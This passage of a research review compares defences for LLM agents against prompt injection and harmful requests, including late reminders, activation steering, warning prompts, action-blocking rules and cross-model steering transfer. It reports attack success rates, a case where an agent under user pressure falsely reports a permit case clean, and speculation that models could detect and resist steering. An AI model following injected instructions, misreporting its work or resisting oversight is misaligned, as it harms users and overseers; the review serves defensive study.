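Wang and colleagues also compared the reminder with steering. They took 111 cases in which three Qwen3 models had obeyed an injected instruction, returned to the point just before the harmful action, and tried different interventions. They counted an attempt as successful if the model dropped the injected action and carried on with the user's task.

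| | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned suffix using the vector | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Learned suffix using a random direction | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| One-line reminder | 52% | 47% | 20% |

The reminder clearly worked better than the suffixes here, but the suffixes differ from the usual form of steering. Each consists of eight extra embeddings that an optimiser tuned to make a refusal more likely and to push the activation along a direction. A random direction worked about as well, so the vector contributed little.

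In a further test the researchers changed the activations directly:

h ← h − α(u·h − μ)u

where μ is the average of u·h on clean inputs. If u·h is 5 and μ is 1, a strength of 1 brings the value back to 1, and a strength of 2 takes it to −3, as far below the clean average as it had been above. On Qwen3 14B, the stronger setting succeeded in 68% of 37 cases when applied halfway through the layers, better than the reminder's 52%. So the reminder beats steering only when the operator doesn't know the right layer and strength. In layers outside the middle band, the same strength succeeded just 5% of the time.

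### Placement or the wrong kind of vector?

The vector's original purpose explains some of steering's uneven results. Wang and colleagues found that u responds much more to the presence of an injected instruction than to harm. It flagged harmless instructions in the same wrapper 98% of the time, nearly as often as malicious ones. Reducing that signal could help a model ignore an injection, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model refuse a user's own harmful request, as a refusal vector is meant to do.

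A layer that is good for detecting attacks can be bad for steering. The gap between clean and attacked inputs along u was about 500 times larger in late layers than in early ones, yet steering there almost never worked. Wang and colleagues think the model's action is already determined by then.

Placement is a more likely reason for the reminder's success. The reminder comes after the hostile text and immediately before the action, whereas the safety prompts that failed in Lowet and Kurzeja's padded test were at the far end of the conversation. The gap between DART and ToolShield fits this explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because ToolShield gives general advice about tools and DART gives a direct order to refuse. A better comparison is with a version of the reminder that appeared at the same point but named no particular step. Across four Qwen models, attack success was 50% with this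 version and 44% with the usual one, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the quotation.

Neither study tested the same sentence both at the start of the conversation and just before the action, and neither compared a late reminder with a refusal vector on the same tasks. The most plausible reading so far is that written instructions work better near the action, and that the effect of steering depends heavily on where the vector came from and where it is applied.

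A late reminder can also be fully precomputed. On 32 harmless inputs, Wang and colleagues added a reminder every time, without waiting for the monitor. Qwen3 14B still made a tool call on every input and chose the same function on 94% of them. An operator could therefore repeat a fixed line before each action without using a monitor, at least with a model like this one.

### Warnings and pressure

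Moving a warning won't help if the agent doesn't notice that the warning applies. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, while another model pressured the agent for up to four turns. Each scenario ran under each of two system prompts. One told the agent that it was "trusted to operate independently" within its normal duties. The other said that actions outside normal operations were "rare and strictly prohibited" and told the agent to watch for safety risks.

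Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of all runs. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. The warning lowered the rate for most models. The reductions were large for several models that started with medium or high rates, while the Claude models had little room to improve.

The warning's effect also depended on the type of risk. It helped noticeably when an agent might exceed its authority, pursue the wrong goal or give in to a user. It helped much less with misleading information and long tasks, which were among the most common causes of failure. In one scenario, an agent updating a building permit sees in the records that a fire inspection is still pending. Under pressure from the user, it reports no problem and closes the case. A rule against exceeding its authority does little if the agent has convinced itself that the paperwork is complete.

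The comparison probably overstates how much a warning adds to an ordinary system prompt. Jia and colleagues compared the warning with a prompt that encouraged independence, not with a neutral one, so some of the gap may come from the independence prompt making agents bolder.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

A fixed prompt has a more basic weakness when an agent reads outside text. The operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the same layers process everything. Nothing in the architecture stops the model from treating a sentence on a web page as an instruction. The model has only learned from training that some parts usually carry more authority.

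A system prompt can include a rule to ignore instructions in documents. To follow it, the model still has to identify which sentences are instructions and where they came from, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describes this as an architectural problem that a better system prompt can't remove. It cites a test of 30 agents with 1,054 injections, in which a GPT-4 agent followed about one in four, and more when the attacker reinforced the instruction.

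DART's reminder had the same problem. It quotes the suspicious text and tells the agent not to follow it, but some smaller models followed it anyway. In one group of data-stealing attacks, the reminder raised attack success from 33% to 87% on Qwen3 8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from only about 15 attacks, but Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal in other tests of Qwen3 8B. A safety message that repeats an attacker's words gives the model another chance to follow them, so a fixed reminder that quotes nothing may be safer for small models.

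Training can make models give more weight to trusted instructions, and marking where outside text begins and ends can help them recognise it. Syed and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce the risk without eliminating it. Stronger protection has to limit what reaches the model or what the agent can do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the suspicious text with a note saying it had been withheld, attack success fell to 9% or less on every model tested, including those that the reminder had made more vulnerable. However, the agents usually completed fewer tasks, because the withheld text often contained information they needed.

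Rules that restrict an agent's actions have a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, which blocks tool calls to recipients the user never authorised. In a simulated office chat it stopped every attack on all six models, but on two of them it also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of harmless tasks completed to 40% and 10%. It never intervened when the attacker split a harmful task into permitted steps, because no single step broke a rule.

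## Model size and transfer between models

DART's reminder protected most models but made a few small ones more vulnerable to some attacks, so a safety signal that helps one model can harm another. An operator moving to a larger model needs to know whether the same method still works, whether its side effects grow, and whether the old signal can be reused.

### Steering refusal in Llama 2

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive activation addition on chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question described a dangerous request and offered two answers, one refusing and one complying. The researchers added a refusal vector at one layer at a time and recorded how much more often the model chose the refusing answer.

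The best result at any layer shrank as the models grew. With x as the number of parameters in billions, they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the largest effect. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline is therefore between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also fit three points closely whether or not a general law exists, and this one levels off at 0.08 instead of falling to zero.

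Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Depth alone doesn't fit the results well. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7B, 40 at 13B and 80 at 70B, so if depth explained the drop, the biggest drop should have come between 13B and 70B.

A ceiling on refusal rates could also explain the decline. At all three sizes, subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it, and Ali and colleagues think safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If a model already refuses 95% of the time, adding a vector can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

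The steering strength may matter too. The researchers describe a search over layers but not over strengths. A vector of length 5 is 10% of the length of an activation of length 50 but 2.5% of one of length 200, so the same strength can be relatively weaker in a model with larger activations.

Results from other large models are mixed. Adding Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction worked much better on Llama 3 8B than on Llama 3 70B, but removing it still worked well on Qwen 72B.

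### More steerable concepts in Pythia

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a different trend in Pythia, a family of research models without safety training. Billa tried to predict which pairs of words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", a steering vector could control.

The prediction comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives the word the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. Billa calculated how often that word was correct at the best layer and counted a concept as steerable if the rate was above 10%.

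| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation between prediction and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first row counts predictions, not successful steering. The measured effect more than tripled between the smallest and largest models, but the 410M model already had the highest value. So steering did not get weaker with size here, but there is little sign that it steadily improved.

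The two studies are compatible. The largest Pythia model is about the size of the smallest Llama 2 model, and choosing between "Europe" and "Asia" is a very different task from refusing a request. A larger model might represent more concepts clearly while its safety training leaves less room to increase refusal.

Billa also ran a small test on refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. Subtracting the refusal direction had more effect at layers where the direction separated the two groups better. Subtracting it at the first layer changed nothing, so a vector that fails at one layer may still work at another.

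### Side effects in larger Qwen models

Steering vectors for unrelated traits can have larger side effects on bigger models. Li and colleagues tested the vectors for their nine traits, such as sycophancy and self-awareness, on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the average absolute change in attack success, in percentage points. Prefix injection and refusal suppression are the two ready-made jailbreaks they used.

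| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Prefix injection | 1.4 | 13.5 | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| Refusal suppression | 3.3 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the effects grow with model size. This is true for jailbreaks, except for the drop between the 14B and 32B models under prefix injection. On plain requests, the changes were, if anything, smaller in the largest model.

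Overlap with the refusal direction also mattered more in larger models. Under refusal suppression, each 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity was associated with 3.2 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength in the 3B model, 6.6 in the 7B, 15.4 in the 14B and 24.2 in the 32B. The researchers steered each model at a different relative depth, from 63% to 75% of the way through its layers, which may explain some of the difference between models.

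The plain-request results are compatible with the decline in Llama 2. Jailbreaks may reverse the trend because they bring a model closer to the point where it could either refuse or comply. Suppose the probability of refusal is σ(z), where σ is the squeezing function used in DRO. For a plain harmful request with z = 3, lowering z by 1 reduces the probability from 95% to 88%. If a jailbreak has already lowered z to 0, the same decrease reduces it from 50% to 27%, a drop about three times as large.

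A small model that already answers most jailbreaks would have less room to get worse. At z = −3, the same push reduces refusal only from 5% to 2%. Li and colleagues report that the larger Qwen models started with lower attack success rates, which fits this explanation, but they did not test the explanation directly.

The studies also measured different effects. Ali and colleagues looked for the largest intended increase in refusal on two-choice questions, while Li and colleagues averaged unintended changes in free-form answers. A larger model could well be hard to steer with a refusal vector on a plain question and still be sensitive to a sycophancy vector during a jailbreak.

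### Models that recover while answering

A model can sometimes correct itself while steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. Most of the steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features.

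In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, and the second explanation was mostly on topic.

This model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models each improved less than 1% of their answers this way. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

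Something other than size may explain the gap. The models also differ in architecture and training, and the researchers steered Llama 70B at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through the model compared with 48% to 62% in the others. Steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. The researchers chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer results.

Reading its own off-topic text seems to be enough to make the model correct itself, even if it can't detect the steering vector. Steering makes the correction harder. When McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 70B the off-topic openings without steering, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched test with steering, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

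Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. The researchers kept steering the model and scored what it wrote next. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The on-topic passage was as long as the correction, so length alone can't explain the extra improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues left safety steering to future work. Models may resist it less, because a refusal is an ordinary answer and may not look like a mistake. The researchers excluded directions with abstract meanings, such as one for rejecting a request diplomatically, for a similar reason.

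An operator's prompt about staying on task could make resistance more common, which might weaken a safety vector used with it. Instructing Llama 70B to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, and the instruction had larger effects in larger models.

Some models can also report steering when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lindsey in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injected concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy but found that this training weakened refusals. *Steering Awareness* (2025) raises the possibility that a capable model could detect steering and decide whether to resist it.

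### Moving a vector to another model

An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a steering vector from one of these models can't be added directly to another. Mistral 7B's activations are the same length as Llama's, but each model learns to arrange information differently, so Llama's refusal direction might affect something unrelated in Mistral.

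*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) connects two models by running the same neutral text through both and fitting a linear map. If h_A and h_B are their activations, then

h_B ≈ Mh_A + c

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant c cancels and the vector for model B is Mr.

Suppose model A has two numbers in each activation and model B has three. Let M turn (a, b) into (b, a, a + b), and let c be (1, 0, 0). The harmful mean from the earlier example, (3, 1), becomes (2, 3, 4), and the harmless mean, (1, 1), becomes (2, 1, 2). The difference is (0, 2, 2), the same vector M gives when applied to the original vector, (2, 0).

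*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar map to steer large models with vectors from small ones, but its formula keeps the constant. In the example, that would give (1, 2, 2). The extra 1 is unrelated to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the formula would add the same constant to every other vector.

*PRISM* (2026) fits a map between a smaller model and a larger one from the same family using only harmless inputs, so developers don't need to collect harmful examples for the larger model. However, a map fitted to ordinary text may be inaccurate for directions that matter mainly when a request is harmful.

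Transferring steering vectors within a model family has worked for several kinds of behaviour. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. The transferred vectors usually had similar effects to the originals.

*VERS* (2026) transferred a vector across a much larger size gap, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 235 billion. The vector shortened the larger model's reasoning and reduced expressions of self-doubt in it. The researchers still had to tune the vector's strength for each model, and it was not a safety signal.

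Developers can also use a small model just to decide which steering vectors are worth building for a larger one. Billa's logit-lens scores from Qwen 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama 8B. Developers might therefore skip building a vector when its score is weak, although the test used single words, not refusals.

### CREST: one model guides another

Fine-tuning a model for a specialised job can weaken its refusals. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) presents CREST, a method intended to restore them using a general-purpose model from a different family. CREST uses Llama 3.1 8B to guide models specialised for code, mathematics and medicine.

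Before using the method, the researchers run 100 safe and unsafe prompts through the guidance model and the specialised model. They pick the layer of the guidance model where safe and unsafe prompts differ most, find the layer at the same relative depth in the specialised model, and fit a linear map W between the two layers. They also build a detection vector from the specialised model's own activations.

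When a request arrives, the specialised model first writes up to 15 tokens without steering. CREST calculates a threat score s from the resulting activation and compares it with a threshold τ. Below the threshold, the model continues as usual. Otherwise the strength is

α = α_max × σ(10(s − τ))

A score just above the threshold gives half the maximum strength, and a score 0.1 above it gives about 73%.

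The guidance model then processes two texts: the request with a safety prompt in front of it, and the opening that the specialised model has just written. The difference between its activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d for this particular request. CREST translates this direction and adds it to the specialised model's activation:

h ← h + αρWd

Here ρ is the average length of an activation at that layer, which adjusts for models with larger or smaller activations. The steering stops after 50 tokens.

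CREST is only partly precomputed. The map, detection vector and threshold are ready in advance, but d depends on the request, and the operator has to keep both models in memory. In a timing test on coding tasks, CREST took 1.3 times as long as the specialised model alone.

The table compares guidance models. For code, a lower figure is better. The mathematics column gives the share of safe responses on XSTest, and the medical column gives refusals of unsafe requests.

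| Guidance model | Insecure code | Mathematics model, safe responses | Medical model, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 91% | 99% |

With Llama as the guide, scores for coding, mathematics and medical knowledge changed by no more than about one percentage point, but the safety gains were modest. Insecure code fell by four percentage points, or about 14 of 351 tasks, which Gan and colleagues describe as a 22.2% improvement. Shortening the unsteered opening to 5 tokens or lengthening it to 25 halved that gain.

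The map is also based on only 100 examples, which can cover at most 100 independent directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. CREST could translate a safety direction poorly if much of it lies outside those directions.

Gan and colleagues argue that a specialised model may no longer have a reliable refusal direction of its own. Yet CREST detects unsafe requests from that model's own activations, so these must still differ to some extent between safe and unsafe requests. A vector built from the specialised model would be a useful comparison, especially since Abu Shairah and colleagues recovered such a vector from the Dolphin models by adding a safety prompt while recording activations. Gan and colleagues did not test CREST against jailbreaks.

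### Reusing a prompt

A written safety prompt can be given to any chat model, so transferring it requires no mapping between models. A soft prompt is tied to one model's embeddings, and a steering vector to one model's activations. Optimised strings of ordinary tokens can be copied as text, but they were optimised for their effect on a particular model.

The same safety prompt can affect models differently, and a model's total size is a poor guide to how well the prompt will work. With the same one-sentence prompt, Gemma 3 4B gave fewer harmful answers than the 1B model but refused more harmless requests. DART's one-line reminder worked about equally well on Qwen3 14B and 32B but much less well on Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

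### How large the tested models are

xAI has tested written safety prompts on Grok 4, whose size it does not publish. The table lists large models of known size for each kind of signal.

| Signal | Model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety prompt | Llama 2 70B | Röttger and colleagues |
| Optimised ordinary tokens | Gemma 3 4B | Dherin and colleagues |
| Soft prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Chen and colleagues |
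| Refusal direction, no gate | Qwen 72B | Arditi and colleagues |
| Gated steering (activation capping) | Llama 3.3 70B | Lu and colleagues |
| Edit to the weights | Qwen2.5 14B | Abu Shairah and colleagues |

The evidence for larger models is weakest for optimised prompts. The DRO prompts that targeted harmful requests were made for 7B models, and the soft prompts for 8B models were designed to defend against prompt injection instead.

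Researchers have also steered larger models for purposes other than safety. *VERS* tests steering on a 235B model, and Billa cites a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to change its behaviour. These results make it plausible that safety vectors could affect very large models, but they are not evidence that the vectors would reduce harmful answers without raising over-refusal.
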